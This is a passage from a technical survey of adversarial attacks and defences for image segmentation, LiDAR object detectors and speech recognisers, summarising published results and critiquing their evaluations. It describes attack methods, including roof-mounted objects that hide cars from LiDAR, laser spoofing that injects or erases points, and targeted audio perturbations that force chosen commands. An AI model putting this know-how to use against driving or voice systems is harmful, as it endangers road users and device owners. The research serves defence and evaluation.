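| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

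After 50 epochs of adversarial training with two attack steps, a network that started from the ordinary backbone had 2.6% pixel accuracy at 4/255. Starting from robust pre-trained weights, with nothing else changed, raised this to 86.7%. Croce and colleagues point out that the same short schedule is enough to train a robust classifier on ImageNet. One likely reason it is enough there is that an ImageNet epoch covers about 1.28 million images, while an epoch on their PASCAL VOC training set covers only 8,498.

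The sixfold reduction in compute comes from training for 50 epochs instead of 300. Two-step training needs three passes per image, including the weight update, so 50 epochs take 3 × 50 × 8,498, or about 1.3 million passes, and 300 epochs take about 7.6 million. The ordinary backbone needed 300 epochs to come close to what the robust one reached in 50. PIR-AT with two attack steps still needs three times as many passes as 50 epochs of ordinary training, and six times as many with five steps.

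The compute saving also depends on someone else having already trained the backbone. Fifty epochs of two-step adversarial training on ImageNet take roughly 190 million passes, although on much smaller images. Croce and colleagues avoided this computation by using public backbones. A ConvNeXt-S with only 50 epochs of this pre-training was good enough, leading to 89.1% pixel accuracy and 66.0 mIoU at 4/255.

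With five attack steps and 300 epochs, the ordinary backbone caught up. On PASCAL VOC, the robust start therefore mostly saves time and does not raise the level that training can eventually reach. In Li and colleagues' tests on object detectors, however, longer adversarial training from an ordinary backbone levelled off far below the level reached from a robust one.

PIR-AT also works on the older PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, where DDC-AT scored zero. It kept 81.5% pixel accuracy and 47.7 mIoU at 4/255, so its robustness cannot come only from the newer architecture. But its clean mIoU was 68.9, seven points below DDC-AT's. The stronger ConvNeXt backbone is probably much of the reason the table shows a very small loss of clean accuracy.

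### A harder dataset

Croce and colleagues believe their networks are the first robust ones for ADE20K, which has 150 classes plus background. The table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU for UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T.

| Training on ADE20K | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.5 / 41.1 | – | – |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone, 5 steps, 128 epochs | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 24.6 / 3.3 |
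| PIR-AT, 5 steps, 32 epochs | 68.8 / 25.2 | 56.2 / 13.7 | 30.6 / 5.0 |
| PIR-AT, 5 steps, 128 epochs | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |

Starting from a robust pre-trained network helps here too. Under attack, 32 epochs of training from one give better results than 128 epochs without it. But adversarial training lowers clean mIoU much more than on PASCAL VOC, by 9.4 points, or almost a quarter of what ordinary training achieves. An attack at 4/255 reduces mIoU further, to 17.2. A larger backbone, ConvNeXt-S, hardly improves this, reaching 17.9. Segmenter, a transformer-based network less than half the size of the UPerNet model, reached 14.9.

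Gradient masking could mislead SEA, so Croce and colleagues partially checked for it by testing the PIR-AT Segmenter on adversarial images made on other networks. At 12/255, images made on an ordinary Segmenter lowered the PIR-AT model's pixel accuracy from 69.1% to 68.3%, and images made on an adversarially trained one lowered it to 57.4%. SEA, attacking the network directly, lowered it to 8.9%. If the network's gradients were masked, it would be surprising for SEA, which uses them, to lower accuracy so much more than the transferred images did.

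### Averaging per class or per image

Halmosi and colleagues tested two of the PIR-AT networks on PASCAL VOC at 8/255. Their ten attacks reduced the ConvNeXt-T version to 71.8% pixel accuracy and 32.8 mIoU, close to the 71.7% and 34.6 measured with SEA. However, they object to the way mIoU is usually averaged.

Let TP be the number of pixels of class c that the network labels correctly in image n, FP the number it wrongly labels as c, and FN the number of pixels of c that it misses. The usual score pools the pixels of all N images before dividing, and then averages over the C classes:

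Per-class mIoU = (1/C) Σ_c [ Σₙ TP / Σₙ (TP + FP + FN) ]

The alternative divides within each image and averages afterwards:

Per-image mIoU = (1/NC) Σₙ Σ_c [ TP / (TP + FP + FN) ]

The second formula gives 0/0 for a class that appears in neither the image nor the prediction. The clean scores reported below make sense only if the average skips such classes.

Suppose the test set has two images of 10,000 pixels each. Image A shows a bird that covers 5,000 pixels, and image B shows one that covers 100. Under attack, the network correctly labels 4,500 pixels of the large bird and labels everything else, including the whole small bird, as background.

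| IoU | Bird | Background | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both images pooled | 4,500/5,100 = 88.2% | 14,900/15,500 = 96.1% | 92.2% |
| Image A | 4,500/5,000 = 90.0% | 5,000/5,500 = 90.9% | 90.5% |
| Image B | 0/100 = 0% | 9,900/10,000 = 99.0% | 49.5% |

Pixel accuracy is 97% and the per-class mIoU is 92.2%, but the per-image mIoU is only 70.0%, the mean of 90.5% for one image and 49.5% for the other. Only the per-image score makes it obvious that one of the two birds is missing from the prediction.

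Halmosi and colleagues found that the attacks cut the ConvNeXt-T network's per-class mIoU from 72.1 to 32.8, but its per-image mIoU from 74.1 to 13.2. The ConvNeXt-S network's per-image mIoU fell similarly, from 75.1 to 12.9. They conclude that PIR-AT networks learn to be robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. In their examples, the attack removes small birds from the segmentation entirely but leaves much of a large one. The attacks also reduce accuracy more on objects than on background. On object pixels alone, the ConvNeXt-T network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 53.0%.

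A bias against small objects can hardly explain a per-image score of 13, although such a bias is plausible, and the robust detectors of Li and colleagues also lost a larger share of their precision on small objects. In the example, image B still scores 49.5% when the network misses its only object, because the background is still right. The problem with this explanation is clearer under four of the ten attacks, which left the ConvNeXt-T network with over 90% pixel accuracy and a per-class mIoU of about 65 to 69 but had already reduced its per-image mIoU to about 20.

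Stray patches of wrong classes could produce such a pattern. If the network also scattered a few pixels of four other classes over image B, each would count as a class with an IoU of zero, and the image's score would drop to about 16%. These pixels would barely change the per-class score if the other classes were common elsewhere in the test set. The pattern could also arise if the clean and attacked scores were calculated differently. In either case, the fall to 13 is not a reliable measure of lost small objects.

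The test budget was also twice the training budget of 4/255. At 4/255, the ConvNeXt-T network keeps 64.9 of its 75.2 points of per-class mIoU, and neither group reports a per-image score. The objection is a good reason for developers to report both averages, but it does not show that PIR-AT fails within the limits it was trained for.

### EroSeg-AT and other new inner attacks

Some researchers have kept the ordinary backbone and looked for better training examples. EroSeg-AT, the method of Song and colleagues, begins each attack with pixels that the network labels correctly but with a confidence below 0.8. The threshold then rises at every step t:

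τₜ = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

It reaches 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three, so the attack soon includes most of the pixels that are still classified correctly. The idea is that a network uses neighbouring pixels to correct isolated mistakes, and that errors spreading outwards from weak spots overcome this correction. The attack also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels a weight of 0.3.

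The table shows mIoU on PASCAL VOC for PSPNet trained with seven-step inner attacks and tested at a budget of 8/255. RP-PGD is a 2025 attack that concentrates on object regions and boundaries, and CW is the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Inner attack in training | Clean | CW | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 13.4 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| PGD | 56.2 | 36.6 | 28.4 | 18.0 |
| SegPGD | 57.5 | 37.5 | 27.7 | 17.1 |
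| RP-PGD | 62.3 | 37.9 | 30.5 | 20.1 |
| EroSeg | 63.3 | 39.1 | 32.7 | 21.9 |

Among the defended networks, EroSeg-AT scores highest in every column. Under 20-step PGD, it beats the next best method by 0.5 to 1.8 points across two networks and two datasets. On clean images, its lead over plain PGD training is larger, at seven points here.

These attacks are far weaker than SEA's three 300-step runs. Doubling the PGD steps from 10 to 20 lowered EroSeg-AT's score by almost 11 points, so more steps would very likely lower it further. The undefended network still scored 6.2 points, whereas stronger attacks reduce such networks to zero. DDC-AT's scores were similar under 10 and 20 steps of PGD, but stronger attacks reduced them to zero. Like DDC-AT, EroSeg-AT trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. EroSeg-AT may be a better source of training examples than PGD, but these tests do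 not establish that the resulting networks are robust.

*FSPGD* (2025) uses an attack that disturbs the network's internal features. Training on the resulting examples gave competitive or better mIoU on PSPNet and DeepLabv3. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) collects published results, including those for PIR-AT, and concludes that segmentation networks still fall well short of being reliable under attack.

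### Promptable models

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines any object a user marks with a point or a box, but does not name its class. In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) judged that full adversarial training of such a large model would take too much computation and would probably damage what it had already learned, so they adjusted only 512 of its 93.7 million parameters.

The method adapts the convolutional layers at the end of SAM's image encoder. It factors each weight matrix as W = U P Vᵀ, where U and V describe directions in the feature space and the diagonal matrix P sets how strongly the layer responds along each one. Training changes only P. The training images come from PASCAL VOC, with perturbations of up to 16/255.

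Under the strongest attack, the original SAM scored an mIoU of 6.4 on held-out PASCAL VOC images, and the tuned model scored 35.0. The gain carried over to COCO, where mIoU rose from 5.9 to 29.6. Tuning nearly all the parameters gave only 8.7 on PASCAL VOC under the same attack, a result Long and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

On clean images with box prompts, mIoU fell from 87.1 to 80.9 on PASCAL VOC and from 94.0 to 74.0 on SA-1B, SAM's original training set. With point prompts, it rose from 53.5 to 71.3 on PASCAL VOC. A single point often doesn't show whether the user means a whole object or part of it, and tuning on PASCAL VOC may simply have taught the model to prefer whole objects.

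Long and colleagues describe tuning on a prepared set of adversarial images, not on new ones generated against the current weights. They also do not say that they regenerated the test attacks against the tuned model. Their scores therefore show resistance to adversarial images like those used in tuning, and an adaptive attack might undo much of the gain.

Newer promptable models remain easy to fool without a defence. SAM 3 accepts a short phrase and finds every matching object. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a single perturbation of at most 10/255 that works on many different images. With text prompts, it cut SAM 3's mIoU on still images from 87.5 to 0.1. The researchers found that distorting the input or pruning the network helped little, and they did not test adversarial training.

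### Medical images

*Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes adversarial training as a mainstream defence for medical segmentation and proposes adding a wavelet-based module to it. The training it describes mixes clean and adversarial images, as the failed early defences did, so medical results obtained with this method need equally strong tests.

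A more encouraging result comes from a related task. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) studied a U-Net, a design common in medical segmentation, that classifies and locates features in CT images. Adversarial training lowered the success rate of an optimisation-based attack from nearly 50% to 7% for classification, and to 13% when the training also covered localisation. It did not reduce performance on the task itself. Segmentation is a different problem because it requires labelling every pixel, and adversarial training may reduce performance more there.

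Defences that leave the network unchanged have had less success. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) tested ways to clean up attacked images before a U-Net processed them. This partly countered noise added near the edges of a nodule, but no defence gave a statistically significant improvement against an attack on the image's frequency components.

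## LiDAR and point-cloud perception

A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses in a fixed pattern of directions, times the reflections to measure distance, and turns each reflection into a point with three coordinates. The sensor used for the KITTI driving scenes has 64 laser lines, covers the full circle and reaches about 120 metres. One sweep produces a point cloud, which is an unordered set of these points. The points thin out with distance. At the resolution of the newer and larger Waymo dataset, neighbouring beams land about 5 centimetres apart on a car 20 metres away and about 12 centimetres apart at 50 metres.

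A detector turns these points into boxes, each with a position, size, heading and class. Voxel-based detectors such as SECOND divide the space into small cells, average the points in each cell and run 3D convolutions over the occupied cells. PointPillars uses vertical columns instead of cells, which produces a flat bird's-eye image. Point-based detectors such as PointRCNN compute features directly from the points, without a grid.

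### Which changes a real attacker can make

An attack on a point cloud can move points, add them or remove them. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats all three as edits to the detector's digital input, so the attacker needs access to the data inside the vehicle.

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* that many edited point clouds could never come from a real sensor. The lasers point in fixed directions, so a point cannot move sideways off its beam. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) reply in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* that such changes are plausible even without an attacker, because real sensors make range errors, miss dark surfaces and pick up pulses from other cars. But these faults do not move every point in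 the direction that most harms detection, so shifting all the points by a few centimetres is more of a stress test than a realistic roadside attack.

An outside attacker has two physical options, which are placing a specially shaped object in the scene and spoofing the sensor. An object always yields a valid scan because the sensor really measures it. In spoofing, the attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor to create false returns or suppress true ones. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) lists what spoofing hardware has achieved. An early attack injected 140 points, and a later system called PLA-LiDAR injected 4,200, enough to replay the recorded shape of a whole car. Another device erased 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide. At 20 metres, a 20-degree sector is about seven metres wide, enough to contain a car.

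Among digital attacks, those that add points most closely resemble physical spoofing, although spoofing is more restricted. For example, a false point behind a real surface has no effect, and one in front of a real surface hides it. Digital attacks that remove points are less like their physical counterpart. They typically delete a small share of the points, individually chosen for their influence on the detector, whereas a spoofer blanks out a whole sector and sometimes fails to fire at all.

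### An object on the roof

Tu and colleagues designed an object that hides a car from LiDAR detectors when it sits on the roof, where people already carry canoes and furniture. The object started as a spherical mesh with 162 vertices. They simulated which LiDAR beams would hit it and moved the vertices to lower the detector's confidence in every bounding box near the car. They optimized a single mesh to work on all the cars in the dataset.

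PIXOR, the main target, records only whether each cell contains a point, which blocks the gradient, so the attack on it used a genetic algorithm that keeps the best of 16 meshes, recombines the others and adds random changes. The finished object hid 77.3% of the cars that PIXOR had previously detected. The attack was less effective against PointPillars (57.5%) and PointRCNN (32.3%), each attacked with its own mesh. Ordinary shapes also worked. For example, a couch hid the car in 23.3% of cases unaltered, and in 68.6% after the attack had moved its corners by at most 3 centimetres.

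They then retrained PIXOR in two ways. In the simpler one, they put a random shape on one car in every training scene. In the other, a low-compute form of adversarial training, they updated the mesh once for each update of the detector and reset it to a random shape every 30 steps. The table shows how often a new object, optimised against the retrained detector, hid the car.

| Success of the attack on PIXOR (Tu and colleagues) | Free shape | Couch | Canoe | Clean AP |
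|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.3% | 68.6% | 59.5% | 74.4 |
| Random shapes | 14.4% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 74.9 |
| Adversarial training | 10.8% | 5.6% | 18.7% | 74.0 |

Adversarial training gave the best results on every object and barely reduced precision on clean data. But training on random shapes produced most of the gain, which suggests that the PIXOR detector failed largely because its training data had included almost no cars with cargo on the roof. The trial was small, used one detector, ran entirely in simulation, and covered objects in only one position on the car.

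### Three attacks on KITTI and Waymo

Zhang, Hou and Yuan attacked eight detectors by editing points freely. Their score is mAP, average precision averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The three attacks work as follows:

- To move points, PGD takes 40 small steps, and no point may end up more than 10 centimetres from where it started.
- To remove points, the attack computes how strongly the loss depends on each point's position and deletes the most influential ones. It does so in ten rounds, until 2% of the cloud is gone.
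- To add points, the attack copies the most influential points (164 of them on KITTI) and then shifts the copies to raise the loss.

Attacks that moved points reduced accuracy the most on average, but the effect varied widely between detectors. On KITTI, PointPillars fell from 67.2 to 4.9 mAP, while SECOND fell only from 69.6 to 49.3.

Much of SECOND's apparent robustness comes from a flaw in the PGD attack. Because the network averages the points in each cell, they all receive the same gradient, and the attack pushes them in the same direction. SECOND's cells are also only 5 centimetres wide, so many points cross into a neighbouring cell, where the gradient no longer predicts their effect. With a perturbation limit of 7 centimetres, PGD raised SECOND's score by about 3%. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that the attack worked better on such detectors when they reversed its direction, and they used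 the reversed version from then on.

An attack that works better when it steps in the wrong direction is not following a useful gradient. Transferred attacks confirm the problem. SECOND kept 71% of its clean mAP under the direct attack, but only 50% when the altered scans were generated using PointRCNN and 48% when they were generated using a segmentation network. Transferred attacks that beat direct ones are usually a sign of gradient masking.

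The study also shows why defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks. Under attack, PointPillars kept 7% of its clean mAP, and rotating the scan by 22.5 degrees before detection raised this to 60%. An attack adapted to the rotation reduced it to 8%.

### Balanced adversarial focal training

Zhang, Hou and Yuan adapted adversarial training by training a separate detector for each type of attack and adding attacked scans to its training data. To save time, they ran the attack used in training for a single step. When the attack moved points, they also limited the movement to 5 centimetres, half the distance used in testing.

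Their own method, balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), computes one loss on the clean scan and one on the attacked scan, and weights the two according to their size:

p_clean, p_adv = softmax(−L_clean, −L_adv)

w = −(1 − p)² · ln p + 0.5, for each p

L = (w_clean · L_clean + w_adv · L_adv) / (w_clean + w_adv)

The softmax turns the losses into two shares that add up to 1, with the larger share going to the smaller loss. If the clean loss is 1 and the adversarial loss is 2, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and after scaling, the final weights are 0.30 for the clean scan and 0.70 for the attacked one. The formula gives more weight to the larger loss, so training concentrates on whichever version of the scan the detector currently handles worse, although the stated purpose is to stop one loss from overshadowing the other.

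The table gives the KITTI results for moved points, with clean mAP first and mAP under attack second. Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested the training methods only on KITTI.

| Detector | Reads | Ordinary | Adversarial training | BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Voxels | 69.6 / 49.3 | 65.6 / 85.0 | 70.4 / 77.3 |
| Voxel-RCNN | Voxels | 74.4 / 59.7 | 73.2 / 69.7 | 76.6 / 78.4 |
| PDV | Voxels | 75.9 / 46.8 | 71.7 / 87.6 | 74.3 / 76.6 |
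| Part-A² | Voxels | 74.9 / 56.2 | 72.7 / 83.3 | 74.1 / 82.1 |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and points | 71.0 / 35.4 | 73.3 / 60.5 | 75.2 / 67.5 |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 67.2 / 4.9 | 64.7 / 47.2 | 65.2 / 44.9 |
| 3DSSD | Points | 71.5 / 13.6 | 69.9 / 34.7 | 71.3 / 31.8 |
| PointRCNN | Points | 72.6 / 10.5 | 70.9 / 38.4 | 72.3 / 35.2 |

Several voxel detectors score higher under attack than on clean scans, SECOND by almost 20 points. An attacker can always leave the scan unchanged, so a detector's worst-case score cannot be higher than its clean score, and the attack has clearly failed. It may even help the detector, because it uses the true boxes to decide how to shift the points, and a detector trained on such shifts could learn to infer the boxes from them. The single-step inner attack makes this kind of shortcut more likely. These figures don't measure robustness, and attacks transferred from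 PointRCNN would have been a better test.

The last three rows are more credible because the attack seriously degraded those detectors before adversarial training. Adversarial training raised their mAP under attack by 21 to 42 points and lowered it by 1.6 to 2.5 points on clean scans. BAFT made a modest trade-off, recovering 0.5 to 1.4 of those clean points but losing 2 to 3 points under attack. BAFT beat a plain sum of the two losses by 0.75 points on clean scans and 4.1 under attack, but the only such comparison used PDV, one of the detectors on which the attack fails.

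Training against removed points brought smaller gains. Under attack, PointRCNN's score rose from 49.7 to 52.7 with adversarial training and to 53.8 with BAFT, while 3DSSD's did not improve. But BAFT raised all eight detectors' scores on clean data, by 0.6 to 4.8 points. Deleting influential points may simply be good data augmentation, although most of the ordinary detectors were public models, so differences in training could account for part of the gain.

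Adversarial training gave the worst results when the attack added points, cutting PointRCNN's clean mAP from 72.6 to 36.9 and its mAP under attack from 56.8 to 30.4. It did similar harm to 3DSSD. BAFT limited the damage, but both detectors still did worse under attack than with no defence.

### Why the pooling layer matters

Point-cloud classifiers, which give one label to a single object, are easier to test. The standard ones compute features directly from the points, so gradients reach every coordinate. The main dataset, ModelNet40, contains 12,311 CAD models in 40 classes, scaled so that coordinates run from −1 to 1. Attacks can usually move each coordinate by up to 0.05.

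Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, broke two existing defences. One of them, DUP-Net, deletes outlying points and then fills in the surface. Its accuracy was 84.5% under an attack that ignored these steps and 0.0% under one that accounted for them. They then found that the success of adversarial training depended on one layer of the network.

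Since the points have no order, the network needs an operation that gives the same result in whatever order they are listed. PointNet, the best-known design, computes a set of features for each point and uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature. Suppose four points have the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for some feature. Max pooling returns 0.9, and only the first point receives a gradient. With 1,024 points, the other 1,023 contribute nothing to the weight update for that feature. The layer is also easy to attack, since moving one point so that its value becomes 2.0 raises the pooled value to 2.0.

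Other simple operations also have problems. Summing gives every point a gradient but weights all points equally, which lowers clean accuracy. The median is barely affected by single outliers, but it slows the inner attack so much that training never includes strong adversarial examples.

Sorting each feature's values from largest to smallest and learning a weight for each rank worked better. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the four values above give 0.67. After the attack on the last point, the sorted values are 2.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the result rises to 1.26, about half as large an increase as in the maximum. Training can also lower the weight on the top rank if attackers exploit it. Sun and colleagues' own version, DeepSym, replaces the single set of weights with a small five-layer network.

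| Pooling in an adversarially trained PointNet (Sun and colleagues, 2020) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Sorting, one layer (FSPool) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| Sorting, DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Training with 20 attack steps instead of seven raised DeepSym's score to 47.0%, but max pooling's only to about 18.5%. Testing only with FGSM, a single-step attack, would not have revealed these differences. Under FGSM, the network with median pooling scored 77.6% and DeepSym 61.4%.

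### Self-supervised pre-training

A year later, the same group looked for better starting weights, similar to the robust backbones that help image detectors. In *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) pre-trained classifiers on tasks that need no human labels. The most useful task was a 3D jigsaw, in which they cut the object into 27 or 64 cubes, shuffled them and trained the network to predict where each point came from. They then fine-tuned the network adversarially on the real labels.

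With the best pre-training task, robust accuracy on ModelNet40 rose from 37.9% to 52.1% for PointNet and from 62.0% to 67.4% for DGCNN, a network that combines each point's features with those of its neighbours. Clean accuracy changed by about half a point or less. PCT, a transformer, gained only 2.2 points. On ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real indoor scans, DGCNN's robust accuracy rose from 30.9% to 41.3%.

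The choice of network mattered more than the pre-training, since DGCNN without pre-training was still ten percentage points ahead of PointNet with it. Sun and colleagues suggest that features built from a small neighbourhood stop a few shifted points from affecting the whole output. In PCT, by contrast, every point can influence every other. Training on the jigsaw and the labels at the same time helped less, and lowered PCT's robust accuracy from 49.1% to between 41% and 43%. The likely reason is that shuffled objects have very different coordinates from intact ones, so the two tasks interfere.

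These results look sound because AutoAttack did not remove the advantage, and attacks transferred from similar networks were about ten points weaker than direct ones, the reverse of the pattern in SECOND. However, the results cannot be compared with the 2020 figures. A standard PointNet reached 33.6% in the second study before any improvements, the same as DeepSym in the first, probably because the first study also trained on randomly rotated objects.

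The group also trained DGCNN on ScanObjectNN against attacks that remove or add up to 100 points. When the attack removed points, adversarial training raised accuracy from 60.9% to 77.1%, and jigsaw pre-training brought it to 80.7%. When the attack added points, adversarial training raised accuracy from 38.0% to 63.5%, and jigsaw pre-training brought it to 68.2%. Each network was tested only against the kind of attack used in its training. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) instead mixes several kinds of attack in training and adds other defences. Its average accuracy across attacks is 83.45%, though an attacker could exploit a weakness that the average hides. *PointCAT* (2022) replaces the gradient search in the inner attack with a noise generator trained alongside the classifier.

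### Where recent detectors stand

Newer LiDAR detectors are more accurate on clean scans but no harder to attack. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) compared two recent detectors, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, with two older ones, using attacks designed for LiDAR. The table shows the percentage of average precision that each undefended detector lost on the nuScenes driving dataset, first for cars and then for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

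| Loss of AP, % (Chandorkar and colleagues) | Points added | Points moved | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older, pillars) | 85.4 / 36.5 | 10.0 / 23.9 | 25.9 / 17.7 |
| PillarNeSt (recent, pillars) | 32.2 / 54.8 | 20.2 / 38.9 | 24.6 / 41.1 |
| CenterPoint (older, voxels) | 3.9 / 21.9 | 65.5 / 85.8 | 15.1 / 31.7 |
| FocalFormer3D (recent, voxels) | 7.8 / 31.8 | 38.9 / 81.5 | 20.6 / 34.8 |

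Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that pillar-based detectors withstand moved points better than voxel-based detectors do. Zhang, Hou and Yuan had earlier found the opposite: PointPillars lost 93% of its mAP to moved points, and the voxel-based detectors lost far less. Both findings may be right for the attacks used, because the earlier attack could not follow the gradient through small voxels and the newer one evidently does little damage to pillar-based detectors. Neither design is robust when judged by the attack that damaged it more.

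*ATLAS* tests undefended detectors against simulated laser spoofing, with false cars of 100 to 1,000 points placed 15 to 20 metres ahead. Among nine detectors, those that scored higher on clean scans were more robust to point removal but detected more false cars as real. *ATLAS* traces this to the common practice of augmenting training scenes with the points of cars from other scans, which is almost what a spoofer does. However, augmentation with random shapes on roofs made PIXOR safer, so whether augmentation helps depends on whether the pasted objects have the right labels for the attack.

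Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly measured such weaknesses, and little new work covers adversarial training for LiDAR detectors or for systems that combine LiDAR with cameras. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend adding adversarial examples to the training data, which Zhang, Hou and Yuan had already tried.

### Adding a second sensor

An attacker can sometimes defeat a system that combines sensors by fooling only one of them. Zhou (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that combine a camera with radar to detect objects or estimate depth. Moderate changes to the camera image severely degraded both tasks, while changes to the radar data had smaller effects, especially on detection. A fused system can therefore be about as fragile as the sensor it relies on most.

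Hardening the camera side is not simple either. *SABER* (2025), which presents an attack that places a 3D object in the scene, fine-tuned a camera-based detector for two epochs on data that included 10% PGD images. The detector still failed badly when the object appeared, even though *SABER* had optimised the object against the undefended version.

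## Speech recognition

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. The recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure values, usually 16,000 per second. The recogniser first converts the waveform into features, such as the strength of each frequency band in short slices called frames, and then searches for the most likely words (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*). Some newer networks, including wav2vec 2.0, learn their own features from the waveform.

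Most current recognisers produce text in one of two ways. With connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network assigns each character and a blank symbol a probability in every frame. Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks gives the text, so "c–aat" and "cca–t", where "–" is the blank, both become "cat". An attention decoder writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the recording and the tokens it has already produced. OpenAI's Whisper works this way, with a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens.

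Training transcripts list the words but not when each sound occurs, so the CTC loss adds up every possible timing:

L = −ln Σ_π Πₜ pₜ(πₜ)

Here π ranges over the frame labellings that reduce to the correct text, and pₜ is the network's probability for a label at frame t. Suppose the correct text is "a" and there are two frames, in which the network gives "a" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and the blank (–) probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The labellings "aa", "a–" and "–a" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.15, which sum to 0.69, so the loss is 0.37. If an attacker shifts all of the second frame's probability for "a" to another letter, "a–" still has a probability of 0.24. To rule out the correct text by changing that frame alone, the attacker would also have to remove the blank's probability there, because the attack has to work against every possible timing.

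For an attention decoder, the loss is the sum of −ln p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x) over all tokens yₙ of the transcript, where x is the recording. Each prediction depends on the earlier ones, so one wrong token can cause later errors.

### Ruining a transcript or forcing one

An untargeted attack tries to make the transcript useless by raising the loss on the correct transcript. A targeted attack tries to make the recogniser output a particular sentence, such as a command to a voice assistant, by lowering the loss on that sentence.

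Word error rate (WER) can measure both:

WER = 100 · (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference text. Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the attacker wants "open the front door". If the recogniser outputs "turn of a chicken light", four of the five spoken words are wrong, so the WER is 80%. Measured against the attacker's four-word sentence, the same output has four substitutions and one insertion, so the WER is 125%. If the recogniser outputs "open the front door", the WER is 0% against the attacker's sentence but still 80% against the spoken words, because "the" matches.

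An untargeted attack only ruins the transcript, while a targeted attack makes the system output a sentence the attacker chose, which is much more dangerous. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, therefore report word error rate (WER) against both the correct transcript and the attacker's sentence, along with the WER without an attack. A high WER against the attacker's sentence means the system did not output that sentence accurately, but the transcript may still be wrong.

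### How loud the change may be

Researchers usually limit the perturbation δ relative to the speech x, using the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a quieter attack. At 30 decibels, the perturbation has roughly 3% of the amplitude of the speech (10^(-30/20)). At 20 decibels it has 10%, and at 10 decibels almost a third.

In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) treat 20 decibels as noise that does not disturb comprehension and 30 to 40 decibels as imperceptible. These thresholds are approximate, since a hiss that is inaudible under a loud vowel may be obvious in a pause. Some attacks use a model of human hearing to place the perturbation at frequencies where the speech masks it, which makes it harder to notice but does not reduce the amount of noise needed.

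Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation does almost no harm. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) allowed each audio sample to change by up to 0.5% of the recording's peak. Random changes raised the WER of a small Whisper model from 5.3% to 5.5%, while PGD raised it to 76.8% under the same limit.

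### Why the inner attack is expensive

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, consider adversarial training even harder to use for speech than for classification, because strong attacks take much longer to compute. A ten-second recording at 16 kHz contains 160,000 samples, and each attack step has to backpropagate from every output token through the whole recording.

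The number of steps depends on the goal. In their 2022 comparison, Olivier and Raj used 100 steps to ruin a transcript and up to 5,000 to force one. Forced transcripts usually come from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises

L(x + δ, target) · c + ‖δ‖²

The constant c sets the weight given to producing the target sentence relative to keeping the perturbation small. PGD maximizes the loss within a fixed perturbation budget, while this attack keeps reducing the perturbation after it succeeds. The main measure of a defence is therefore how loud a perturbation must be to succeed.

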